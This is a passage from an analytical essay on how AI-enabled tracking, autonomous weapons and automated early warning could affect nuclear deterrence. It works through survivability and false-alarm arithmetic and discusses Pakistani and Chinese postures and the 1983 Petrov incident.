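Let *n* be the number of separate targets and *k* the probability that the attack destroys each one. On average, *n*(1 − *k*) targets survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *k*ⁿ.

| Targets (*n*) | Chance of destroying each (*k*) | Average survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
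| 50 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1,500 | 0.95 | 75 | above 0.999 |
| 1,500 | 0.99 | 15 | above 0.999 |

The smaller force can probably retaliate when *k* is 0.95 but probably cannot when *k* is 0.99, while the larger one still keeps 15 weapons at 0.99. To be 90 per cent sure of destroying every target, an attacker would need *k* to be about 0.998 against 50 targets and 0.99993 against 1,500. Better tracking therefore threatens small arsenals much more than large ones.

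In the formula, *n* is the number of targets, which can be far smaller than the number of warheads. A submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, all of which are lost if it is sunk. If a state's only available warheads are on one submarine, *n* is 1.

The surviving missiles then have to get past any missile defences. Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If each interceptor succeeded or failed independently, four fired at one warhead would stop it 96 per cent of the time, so 44 could cover 11 warheads. That defence would matter to a state left with two or three single-warhead missiles, but hardly at all to one left with 75.

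Even the small state could send decoys with its warheads, or use hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly too low for those interceptors. Machine learning might help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need data that rivals have strong reason to hide or falsify. Pimpale imagines a future defence with about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. In a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a US think tank, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) conclude that space-based interceptors would be expensive and brittle, and that Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures.

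The arithmetic does not show how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a volume from Japan's defence research institute, describes an optimistic school that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. An attacker who took this view would probably be deterred by a 39 per cent chance of retaliation. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been US policy, think reducing retaliation is worthwhile even if some gets through, because losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty.

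Lieber and Press accept that states can still deploy forces able to survive a disarming strike, but say this is getting harder, especially for weaker states. They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons. Among their critics, Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI may improve tracking, but doubt that any leader could be sure enough of destroying submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once. The public technical evidence supports Lieber and Press on silos and on small forces caught at their bases, and their critics on dispersed launchers and on submarines in the open ocean.

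### When one failure disables everything

The formula assumes that each weapon survives or is lost independently of the others. It fails if a single event, such as the severing of a command link, could disable them all. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of cutting the link that carries the launch order, and the state has no other way to retaliate. Even a force of 1,500 missiles would have at most an 80 per cent chance of retaliating, and adding more would not raise that limit.

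Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. In the 1990s the US Defense Department discovered an electronic backdoor through which an outsider could have sent launch orders to its missile submarines. But the American command system now has more than 150 component systems, and states build in backups that use different software and radio frequencies. Just before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled modems on the ViaSat satellite network to disrupt Ukrainian command, but the Ukrainians still mounted a robust defence. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that sophisticated cyberattacks may work only once, against an unsuspecting victim. An attacker also cannot safely rehearse on the real network, because the victim might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a first strike.

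The attacker's own tools can also fail all at once, which makes both the loss of the defender's whole force and a disastrous failure of the attack more likely. Suppose a tracking algorithm has a 90 per cent chance of working as intended, and the attack then destroys each launcher with probability 0.99. The other 10 per cent of the time, decoys defeat it and the probability falls to 0.59. The average is still 0.95, so a force of 50 still keeps an average of 2.5 launchers. But the chance that at least one survives drops to 0.46, from 0.92 if the failures were independent. The attacker, meanwhile, runs a one-in-ten risk of leaving about 20 launchers intact.

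### Doubt without a capability

No government knows the true value of *k*, because nobody can test a disarming strike. Lalwani imagines someone telling the US president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and wonders whether the president would believe it. The Chinese government would still have to consider what might happen if the president did. If a defender with 50 launchers fears that *k* is 0.99 when it is actually 0.8, it will plan as if it would probably have no launchers left after an attack, when it would have about ten.

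The same uncertainty can discourage an attack and still leave the defender afraid of one. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li concluded that China's DF-31 missiles were not guaranteed to survive, given the size of the American arsenal, but that simple countermeasures made it doubtful that the proposed American radar satellites could track them persistently. Neither country could be completely confident of an advantage.

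AI makes the vulnerability of retaliatory forces harder to judge because much of the progress is invisible. A rival can count satellites and interceptors as the United States deploys them, but it may be unable to see that the United States has become much better at analysing data it already collects. Winter-Levy worries that a dangerous advantage could emerge this way without the threatened state noticing. A state may also fear an advantage that doesn't exist, since seeing no sign of a breakthrough doesn't rule one out.

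Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology at first. After disappointments they may trust it too little, and with experience their expectations become more accurate. He is mainly concerned with a military's trust in its own systems, but a government could overrate a rival's systems in the same way. It could find reasons for both fear and reassurance in the public debate. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who worry that superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike possible, with Edward Geist, who thinks AI may do more to help armies deceive each other.

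A rival can also exploit the doubt. Fetter and Sankaran describe how a state might disable part of an opponent's missile defences in a crisis and then claim, truthfully or not, that it could also disable the opponent's nuclear weapons. They warn that leaders who believe their command system is compromised may take destabilising countermeasures even if they are wrong. In a 2022 joint statement, Russia and China accused the United States of combining missile defences with precise non-nuclear weapons for "disarming strikes". The two governments may have exaggerated their alarm for diplomatic effect, but they were describing the kind of attack that American analysts consider so difficult.

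States that fear being disarmed may react well before anyone is able to disarm them. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicts that better tracking will cause arms races, one of the dangers Press described. Winter-Levy adds that states might drive their launchers faster or communicate with them less, both of which make accidents more likely.

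## Fear of losing a conventional war

A government can be confident that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack and still expect its army to lose a war. Russia has the world's largest nuclear stockpile but regards its conventional forces as weaker than those of the United States. Conversely, an island state with one missile submarine at sea may be safe from invasion but would lose its second strike if an enemy found the submarine.

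Fear of a disarming strike and fear of losing a conventional war call for different remedies. A survivable arsenal deters a nuclear attack because the victim would have little left to lose by retaliating. It does less to deter a conventional invasion, because the defender would have to use nuclear weapons first and could expect a nuclear reply. Extra nuclear-armed submarines would therefore reassure a government that fears a disarming strike. A government that fears losing a province within a week instead needs stronger conventional forces, allies, or a believable threat to use nuclear weapons first.

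Automating part of its nuclear forces helps a government that fears losing a conventional war only if it makes defeat less likely, however high the risk of defeat already is. Conventional weakness can still lead a state to adopt riskier nuclear postures. The weaker side may plan to use nuclear weapons earlier, a fast war may leave its leaders too little time to think, and conventional strikes may damage command systems that its conventional and nuclear forces share.

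### Using nuclear weapons first

In the 1950s the United States was the weaker side in Europe, where the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies had larger armies. President Eisenhower relied on a doctrine of massive retaliation. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the plan was to destroy the Soviet bomber force first, once a major war looked imminent. The United States could then use its nuclear weapons to make up for its smaller numbers on the ground.

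Schelling's model of surprise attack leaves out conventional war, but one change brings it in. Suppose that the prospect of conventional defeat lowers the value of holding back from 1 to *v*. As before, *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack, *Q* the chance that surprise succeeds, and *P* the chance that the other side attacks irrationally. Waiting is then the better choice as long as

*P* < 1 − *Qh*/*v*.

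With *h* at 0.9 and *Q* at 0.2, a state at peace can tolerate an 82 per cent chance of attack without striking first. If *v* falls to 0.3, it can tolerate only a 40 per cent chance, and if *v* falls below 0.18, it strikes whatever it expects its opponent to do. The numbers are invented. The model also covers only all-out attacks, whereas a losing state might use a few weapons against an advancing army. But the model shows how fear of defeat can undermine first-strike stability even when secure second strikes keep *Q* low.

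Some American analysts fear that Russia would now escalate early in a war with NATO for the same reason Eisenhower had. In 2014 the US Defense Department wrote that its nuclear forces should show adversaries that they "cannot escalate their way out of failed conventional aggression". Horowitz and colleagues think autonomous weapons could add to the pressure to escalate if they gave one side a decisive advantage, for instance through drone swarms that move and coordinate faster than human-controlled forces. They cite two Russian strategists, Gorbunov and Bogdanov, who suggested in 2009 that military robots might eventually be as effective in battle as nuclear weapons.

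The Russian case also shows how hard it is to tell which fear led a state to build a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that Russian interest in nuclear-armed drones could follow from perceived conventional inferiority. Yet in 2019 he and his colleagues had linked one of these drones, the Poseidon torpedo, mainly to Russian worries about whether a second strike could get through American missile defences. That explanation fits better, because a torpedo aimed at coastal cities would do little to halt an army.

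### Losing too fast

Horowitz set out the argument about speed in *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each shot. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of a talk on the same subject, he concentrated on their potential to speed up operations and reduce human control over choices on the battlefield. Armed forces want the speed because a side that reacts faster can act again before its enemy has responded. But Horowitz warns in *Risky Business*, from the US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative, that fighting at machine speed can also mean losing faster.

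An autonomous aircraft might evade air defences or win a dogfight because it reacts sooner than a pilot. Many such advantages could speed up a whole campaign. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a "battlefield singularity", a point at which events move too fast for human decisions. Horowitz and colleagues worry that leaders in such a war might not notice that defeat was near, and that fear of noticing too late could lead them to use nuclear weapons early. Horowitz also draws on Daniel Kahneman's work on judgment to argue that people under time pressure rely more on intuition and less on deliberate reasoning.

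Suppose a government needs a day to recognise that its army is collapsing and another day to agree on a nuclear response and carry it out. The government has 12 days to spare if the enemy needs two weeks to reach the capital, but only one if the enemy needs three days. It could gain time by settling its response in advance, letting field commanders decide, or using machines to assess how the battle is going.

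It's less clear why a fast ground war should lead to launch on warning, one of the postures Horowitz expects it to encourage. Launch on warning saves missiles from incoming warheads, but it doesn't help stop an advancing army. Even a state whose army is quickly defeated can still fire its missiles afterward, unless the enemy has reached the launchers or the leaders. Speed therefore matters most when the conventional attack also threatens the nuclear forces or their command. Predelegation is a more natural response, since an advancing army may overrun or cut off commanders who have nuclear weapons near the front.

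*When Speed Kills* also gives a reason for restraint. According to Grauer's (2020) summary in *Article Review 137*, the speed of autonomous weapons could reward whoever strikes first, but a government may hold back because it doubts that its own weapons will work and cannot know how the enemy's are programmed to respond. Grauer also reports a historical study by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who found that new nuclear, targeting and command technologies in the Cold War rarely by themselves created reasons to escalate, and mostly accelerated pressures that came from political and military choices. None of those technologies involved fighting at machine speed, but the finding makes it doubtful that faster weapons alone would turn a conventional war nuclear.

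Automation can also give leaders more time. The US Defense Department's Project Maven used AI to sort through drone video that had overwhelmed its analysts. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such tools could give leaders a nearly live picture of enemy forces and reassure them that no surprise attack was under way. They also warn that automation that helps when only one side has it can be harmful when both do. If both sides react faster to gain time, neither may gain any.

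### Command systems that serve both kinds of force

An attacker usually tries to blind an opposing army by striking its headquarters, radars and communications. If nuclear orders travel over the same links, those strikes also weaken the defender's nuclear command. The defender cannot easily tell whether the attacker intended this, and may conclude that a disarming strike has begun. This would be inadvertent escalation. A large arsenal offers little protection against it, because a cut link can prevent launch orders from reaching any of the missiles.

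Autonomous weapons could make such mistakes more likely. Horowitz and colleagues imagine a weapon that hits part of a regional command system without a sign that nuclear forces depend on it, and an autonomous cyber tool that strays into sensitive military networks during a crisis. A commander can give human crews a list of places to avoid, but a program that moves through networks by itself may reach systems whose purpose nobody on the attacking side knows.

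When conventional and nuclear forces share a command network, fear of conventional defeat becomes fear of losing the second strike, and the case for automating parts of nuclear command becomes much stronger. Software that reroutes messages around damaged links would help in both conventional and nuclear war. Governments could also build separate networks, but these cost money, and a state that might need to switch quickly from conventional to nuclear fighting has reasons to use one network for both, as Pakistan chose to do.

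### Pakistan's short-range weapons

In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, Khan (2019), a former Pakistani brigadier, writes that Pakistan's nuclear weapons serve mainly to offset India's stronger conventional forces. Pakistani planners have tried to combine nuclear and conventional command since the country's first nuclear tests in 1998. They also had to decide how much to reveal about when they would use nuclear weapons. If Pakistan signalled that it would use them only in a catastrophe, India would have room to fight a conventional war, but if it threatened to use them over a minor attack, India might call its bluff. Pakistan chose to keep its thresholds secret.

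Indian planners nevertheless looked for ways to fight below the nuclear threshold. Their Cold Start doctrine called for rapid, shallow attacks, on the assumption that Pakistan would not start a nuclear war over a strip of territory. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a short-range ballistic missile. Kazmi (2026), in *Chaghai, Marka-e-Haq and Deterrence by Design*, argues that the missile took away India's confidence that a limited invasion would stay limited. Kazmi advises the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's arsenal, so this is close to an official view. Pakistan calls its wider policy full-spectrum deterrence, meaning nuclear weapons should deter attacks at every level. The Stimson Center's *25 Years After Kargil* puts the ranges of Pakistan's missiles at 60 to 2,750 kilometres.

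Short-range weapons are hard to keep both safe and usable. In peacetime, Pakistan stores its warheads under heavy guard. Khan expects the short-range weapons to leave their garrisons in a crisis, because they would otherwise be vulnerable to attack and too far from the battlefield. Dispersal makes accidents and theft more likely, a risk planners accept so that the weapons survive. A 2007 ordinance let the head of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use, delegate any of its powers to the director of the Strategic Plans Division or to anyone else he thought suitable. The clause made predelegation legally possible, but it doesn't show that any field commander has ever held launch authority.

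In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days. India sent drones to probe Pakistan's air defences and fired BrahMos cruise missiles at its air bases. Pakistan replied with drones and conventional rockets but held back its Babur cruise missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. *Pakistan’s New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited* (Faisal, Khan and Saadia, 2026) explains that Pakistan's nuclear organisation, the Strategic Plans Division, holds all the Baburs, so India and the United States would have taken any move to ready them as preparation for nuclear use. This arrangement left Pakistan with fewer conventional options against a stronger enemy.

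Tasleem (2026), in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, points out that India could have mistaken any Pakistani missile, even one without a nuclear role, for the start of a nuclear attack. Shortly before the United States announced a ceasefire, reports spread that Pakistan had convened its National Command Authority or was about to. Whether or not the authority met, the reports brought nuclear command into a conventional crisis.

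Pakistani writers disagree about whether nuclear deterrence worked in the conflict. Kazmi says that it worked fully because there was no general war. Tasleem replies that the government had promised protection against aggression at every level, and India had struck deep inside the country anyway. A paper from Ifri, a French research institute, finds that deterrence prevented a general war but left India room for limited conventional action. The conflict provides little evidence of what Pakistan would do if it were losing a ground war, since India never sent in the armoured columns that the Nasr is meant to stop.

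### What Pakistan changed afterwards

In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. Faisal and colleagues describe it as having its own weapons, staff and command channels under army headquarters, separate from the nuclear forces. One of its weapons, the Fatah-IV cruise missile, can reach up to 700 kilometres. In a future crisis, Pakistan could strike Indian air bases without using its nuclear-capable Babur cruise missiles.

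According to a 2025 analysis in South Asian Voices, the separation is likely to reduce the risk of nuclear use but make the next conflict more destructive from the start, because Pakistan would reply to Indian strikes in kind. The separation works only if India can tell conventional missiles from nuclear ones. A radar operator tracking an approaching cruise missile cannot directly see what warhead it carries or which headquarters launched it.

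Pakistan's nuclear and conventional chains of command still meet at the top. A constitutional amendment created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command, and The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026) reports that General Aamer Raza was appointed to it in July 2026. The commander oversees nuclear command and reports through the army, according to EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. The Quint reports that authority to use nuclear weapons remains with the National Command Authority under the prime minister. Field Marshal Asim Munir leads both the army and the armed forces, so a strike on army headquarters could still look like an attack on nuclear command.

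Horowitz names Pakistan as a state that might be tempted to automate. Yet its best-known response to the conflict was to acquire conventional options and reorganise its command, and none of these announced changes automates a nuclear decision. Faisal and colleagues describe Pakistani efforts to integrate AI into its forces, but for conventional operations alongside drones, cyber tools and precision weapons. Pakistan could have secret programmes that outsiders haven't noticed. But Khan thought in 2019 that it lagged far behind India in the space and information technologies that modern nuclear command requires, which would make ambitious automation difficult even if its leaders wanted it.

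### From early use to automation

A plan for early nuclear use lowers the threshold at which a leader would order a strike. Predelegation lets someone else make that decision, and automation hands a task to a machine. A state can do any one of these without the others. Eisenhower's planners intended to strike early, but with crewed bombers that flew under the fail-safe procedure. Pakistan threatens early use, but its official policy leaves the decision to a committee of ministers and senior officers.

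Planning to use nuclear weapons early may even be a reason to avoid automation. A government that fires one nuclear weapon at an advancing army presumably hopes to frighten the enemy into stopping. It then needs to watch the reaction, negotiate and decide whether to fire again, which would be harder with a system that launches on preset conditions. Automation would also conflict with Pakistan's secrecy about its thresholds, which it has maintained for more than two decades. Engineers would have to write down a precise threshold to build an automatic trigger, and Pakistan could deter India with it only by convincing India that it existed.

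Conventional weakness is a more plausible reason to automate when the state would otherwise have to rely on predelegation, which means authorizing commanders in advance to launch. If a state places short-range weapons near the front and expects to lose contact with them, it must let the local commanders decide, give up the weapons, or install a device to act in the leaders' place. A government that distrusts its officers might prefer the device. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments also suggest that an automated threat of first use may be easier to believe than one a leader would have to carry out, which would make it useful to a state losing a conventional war. But the experiments tested a threat meant to protect a conquest, and targets might react differently to a threat made in defence of a country's own territory.

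### War plans and cheap drones

Horowitz also doubts that the fear of conventional defeat is as destabilising as it seems. Governments planning for nuclear war already assume that the conventional fighting has gone badly, since that is when they would most likely consider using nuclear weapons. Their plans therefore allow for stress and short deadlines, and even a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence. He accepts that shared command systems complicate this. Plans can also become outdated, for example if they allow three weeks for a decision and the war lasts four days. Dawn's *Reimagining deterrence, 28 years after Chagai* (2026) argues that Pakistan built its posture around fears of mass mobilisation and armoured invasion, although the modern battlefield is very different.

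AI might also narrow the gap in conventional military power between states. Horowitz and colleagues point out that commercial companies drive much of the progress in AI and robotics, and that these technologies spread quickly. A weak state can acquire drones far more easily than stealth aircraft or advanced jet engines. If it can defend itself better, it may rely less on nuclear weapons. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, did serious harm to its opponents in the 2026 war with missiles and one-way attack drones, as Faisal and colleagues note.

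Stronger states can buy drones too, and India used them heavily in May 2025. India claims to have intercepted some of Pakistan's Fatah missiles and plans a nationwide air and missile defence by 2035. Faisal and colleagues write that Pakistan hopes to offset India's larger forces through speed and coordination. If Pakistan succeeds, it will have less reason to use nuclear weapons early, but both governments will have less time to think. Faisal and colleagues also warn that usable conventional options make a limited war more likely to start and harder to contain.

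A state that acquires better conventional weapons may still rely just as much on its nuclear ones. Tasleem thinks Pakistan has moved nuclear weapons away from the centre of its strategy since 2025, while Kazmi insists that the new rocket force adds to nuclear deterrence without replacing any of it. Pakistan's growing stockpile gives Kazmi's view some support. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that it could rise from about 170 warheads to around 200 by the late 2020s if Pakistan keeps building at its current rate.

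## Automated early warning and launch on warning

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. Under launch on warning, a missed attack may destroy missiles that the state could have fired in time, and a false alarm may start a nuclear war. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) suggests that fear of losing its ability to strike back could push a state towards launch on warning. One government might therefore launch on an alarm while another would wait.

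### How sure a leader has to be

Suppose an alarm reaches a leader who can either launch at once or wait to see whether warheads land. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. Launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, and C_false is the resulting harm. If the attack is real and the leader waits, the state loses weapons it could have fired. C_miss is the harm from failing to launch in time, mainly the loss of the state's ability to retaliate. It excludes the damage done by the incoming warheads, because launching would not stop them.

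Launching has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Launching is therefore the cheaper choice once *p* rises above a threshold:

p\* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm from a mistaken launch is 20 for any state. A secure state, with most of its warheads on hidden submarines, loses little by waiting, so its C_miss is 1 and its threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. An insecure state that expects an attack to destroy all its warheads on the ground has a C_miss of 20 and a threshold of 0.5, so it will launch when it judges an attack only slightly more likely than not.

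### How likely an alarm is to be real

An accurate warning system can still produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real, where the prior is the chance of an attack that day before any alarm sounds:

P(attack given alarm) = (prior × 0.99) / (prior × 0.99 + (1 − prior) × 0.001)

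Suppose the prior probability of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000 in peacetime. Ten million such days would bring 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would be real about 1 per cent of the time, so neither state would launch. If the prior probability rises to 1 in 100 in a crisis, 10,000 such days would also bring 99 detected attacks, but only about ten false alarms. An alarm would then be 91 per cent likely to be real, which is above the insecure state's threshold for launching but below the secure state's, so only the insecure state would launch.

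A state with a secure second strike can still launch by mistake. With this system, it launches on warning once it puts the prior probability of an attack at about 1 in 50, while the insecure state does so at about 1 in 1,000.

Governments also choose how sensitive to make their systems and whether two kinds of sensor must agree before an alarm counts. The table compares the system above with a more sensitive one and with one that requires two independent sensors of the original quality to agree.

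| Warning system | Attacks missed | False alarms per quiet day | Chance a peacetime alarm is real | Chance a crisis alarm is real | Chance of a false alarm in a 30-day crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 91% | 3% |
| One sensor, more sensitive | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 50% | 26% |
| Two sensors must agree | 2% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% | above 99.9% | 0.003% |

The more sensitive system is a bad choice by the insecure state's own weighting of missed attacks against mistaken launches, though a government that thinks only about missed attacks will prefer it. Even in the crisis, days without an attack outnumber days with one by 99 to 1, so the extra false alarms would be worth accepting only if missing an attack were at least 99 times as bad as launching by mistake. The two-sensor rule misses twice as many attacks but cuts the insecure state's expected losses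 by about four-fifths. The state's best reason to reject that rule is that ground radars detect a missile minutes after a satellite does, which leaves less time to respond.

### The alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. A siren sounded, and a large red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership.

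According to Horowitz and colleagues, Petrov later recalled "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds that the strike was real at 50/50. He correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Even odds are exactly the insecure state's threshold in the example and far below the secure state's. Petrov also had evidence that the machine didn't take into account, since a real American first strike would almost certainly have involved far more than five missiles. The machine's confidence measured how well the signal matched a launch, not how likely the United States was to attack that night.

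It's hard to say how close this came to war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. But he had no authority to launch, and a few minutes later Soviet radars would have found no missiles. If he had passed the alarm on, the outcome would have depended on whether his leaders waited for the radar results.

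Horowitz and colleagues draw a lesson about design. The screen displayed a conclusion instead of the flash that the satellites had measured. If the screen had displayed "flash", an officer could have doubted the alarm more easily but would have needed time to work out what the flash meant.

### A computer program that looked for signs of attack

In 1983, Soviet leaders already feared that the United States wanted decisive military superiority, and this fear had been growing since the late 1970s. The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer program called VRYAN, an acronym for the Russian words for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It tracked the balance of forces between the two countries and was supposed to show when Soviet leaders would have to strike first to prevent the United States from gaining a decisive advantage.

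VRYAN depended on reports from intelligence officers, who tended to send information that fitted what their leaders already believed, so its assessments reinforced those beliefs. Drawing on a 1990 review by a US presidential advisory board, Horowitz and colleagues add that many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers and may have found a numerical assessment especially convincing. Soviet fear of an attack peaked in November 1983 during Able Archer 83, a NATO command exercise, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some of its forces in case the exercise was cover for a real attack.

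VRYAN affected the prior in the example, the estimated chance of attack before any alarm, though it could not detect a missile itself. If a program like this persuades leaders that the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will treat a satellite alarm as 91 per cent likely to be real when the true figure is 1 per cent. This can happen even if the satellites produce no more false alarms than usual. If a false alarm like Petrov's had come during Able Archer, Soviet leaders might have taken it for the attack they had been expecting.

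Better data would solve only part of this problem. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing to attack may look much like a state preparing to launch because it expects to be attacked. An accurate count of bombers on alert doesn't show which of the two a state is doing.

### China's fear of missing an attack

China is now the main test of whether insecurity makes a government worry more about missed attacks than false alarms. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman 2018) reviews 904 Chinese-language writings on artificial intelligence and autonomy, mostly methodical technical work on improving existing weapons. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Saalman's research shows that Chinese officials fear a sudden attack with weapons their sensors would barely detect. They therefore worry most about missing a real attack, while American officials worry most about false alarms.

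Technical papers are indirect evidence of what leaders fear, since engineers who build sensors naturally write about detection. Chinese strategists have linked AI to nuclear instability more directly. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argued that AI could cause instability by making a country's ability to retaliate less credible, even without destroying it. According to the report, this would put leaders under more pressure to strike first, and an arms race might force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems. American scholars made a similar argument a year later.

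China has since built much of what launch on warning requires. The US Department of War's yearly report on Chinese forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), uses the term "early warning counterstrike" for a Chinese capability similar to launch on warning. According to the report, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, China "probably made progress" on this capability in 2024 and will probably keep training for it through the rest of the decade. The report also found, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, that China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles, very likely to support early warning counterstrike, and that in 2024 and early 2025 it launched two more satellites that probably carry infrared warning sensors.

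Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that these sensors and the chain of command reveal more about Chinese doctrine than the number of warheads does. The chain of command also seems to be built for speed. Saalman's 2026 survey cites research for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute that found nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units.

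The Chinese government denies any change of policy. In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson called the policy "stable, consistent and predictable" and repeated that China would never use nuclear weapons first (China Military Online, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable*, 2026). But a government white paper from November 2025 lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is building. A state can have the means to launch on warning without having decided to do so, and no public evidence settles whether China has made that decision.

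China's motive is somewhat clearer. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China expanded its arsenal from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 mainly in response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences. On this account, Chinese leaders concluded that their small force could no longer reliably strike back. Some US officials and analysts think China wants parity with the United States, the ability to coerce its neighbours, or a force for limited nuclear war. If Zhang is right, China fits the insecurity argument fairly well. But it is also building the usual substitutes for automation, including more warheads, mobile missiles and submarines.

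China's own decisions have also created some of its need for fast warning. Since 2020 it has built about 320 silos in three desert fields, where an attacker can easily find them, and launching on warning is the obvious way to save the missiles inside. If China launched in response to a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first despite its promise never to do so, even if its leaders believed they were under attack.

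### Whether two sensors have to agree

The United States and Russia require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a rule specialists call dual phenomenology. China now has the infrared satellites and radars to follow the same rule, but Richter and Tom (2026) judge in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that it probably has not adopted it. They say secrecy prevents high confidence.

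They rely partly on evidence of what the Chinese military rewards, such as a Chinese military university's publication that praised the head of a Rocket Force research office for removing security measures that slowed command and control. They also point to research on data fusion, in which software, often using machine learning, combines readings from many sensors into a single assessment.

Fusion can make detection faster and compensate for a faulty sensor, but it can also hide whether the sensors agree. A fused score of 95 per cent might come from a satellite and a radar that both tracked a missile, or from a strong satellite reading that outweighed an empty radar screen. An officer who sees only the score cannot tell which, even though requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms a thousandfold in the table above. The two-sensor rule protects against false alarms only to the extent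 that the sensors fail independently, and software that processes both readings can introduce the same mistake into both.

Chinese experts have considered the risk of false alarms. Richter and Tom found studies from China's Air Force Early Warning Academy on why infrared satellites report false launches and how to suppress these errors. An article in the military's newspaper cited false alarms in 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their forces. Richter and Tom found little discussion of political rules that would slow down a launch. They infer that China prefers technical fixes because these do not delay a launch, but think it unlikely that China would automate retaliation itself.

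This inference rests on what Chinese authors publish, and a government would have good reason to keep its launch rules secret. Richter and Tom write that evidence against the inference would include China using separate algorithms for satellite and radar data and showing officers both results, or treating the fused score only as advice.

### Officers who trust the machine

A person in the loop reduces the number of false alarms that reach the leader only if that person is willing to reject them. If the watch officer in the example rejected nine out of ten false alarms, the leader would receive one every 10,000 quiet days instead of every 1,000. An officer who trusts the machine and rejects only one in ten would barely help, letting one through about every 1,100 days.

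The evidence for automation bias comes mostly from aviation and air defence. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had none. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that the people without the aid did better. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

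The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 showed the same tendency in war. US Army investigators found widespread automation bias in Patriot units, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Patriot crews now train on similar cases, so the problem can be at least partly corrected.

Neither case closely matches nuclear warning. A Patriot crew may have seconds to decide and fears for its own life if it misses a missile. A nuclear watch officer has somewhat longer and knows that a mistake could kill millions, which might encourage doubt. But a Patriot crew sees real aircraft every day and can learn how its system fails, while an officer in a nuclear warning centre may serve for years without seeing a real attack or a serious false alarm.

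Insecurity could make automation bias worse. A government that fears missing an attack may punish officers more severely for rejecting an alarm than for passing one on. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Chinese officials may be prone to automation bias because they publicly describe AI-supported decisions as a potentially decisive advantage. This is speculative, since public enthusiasm is weak evidence of how an officer would behave during an alarm.

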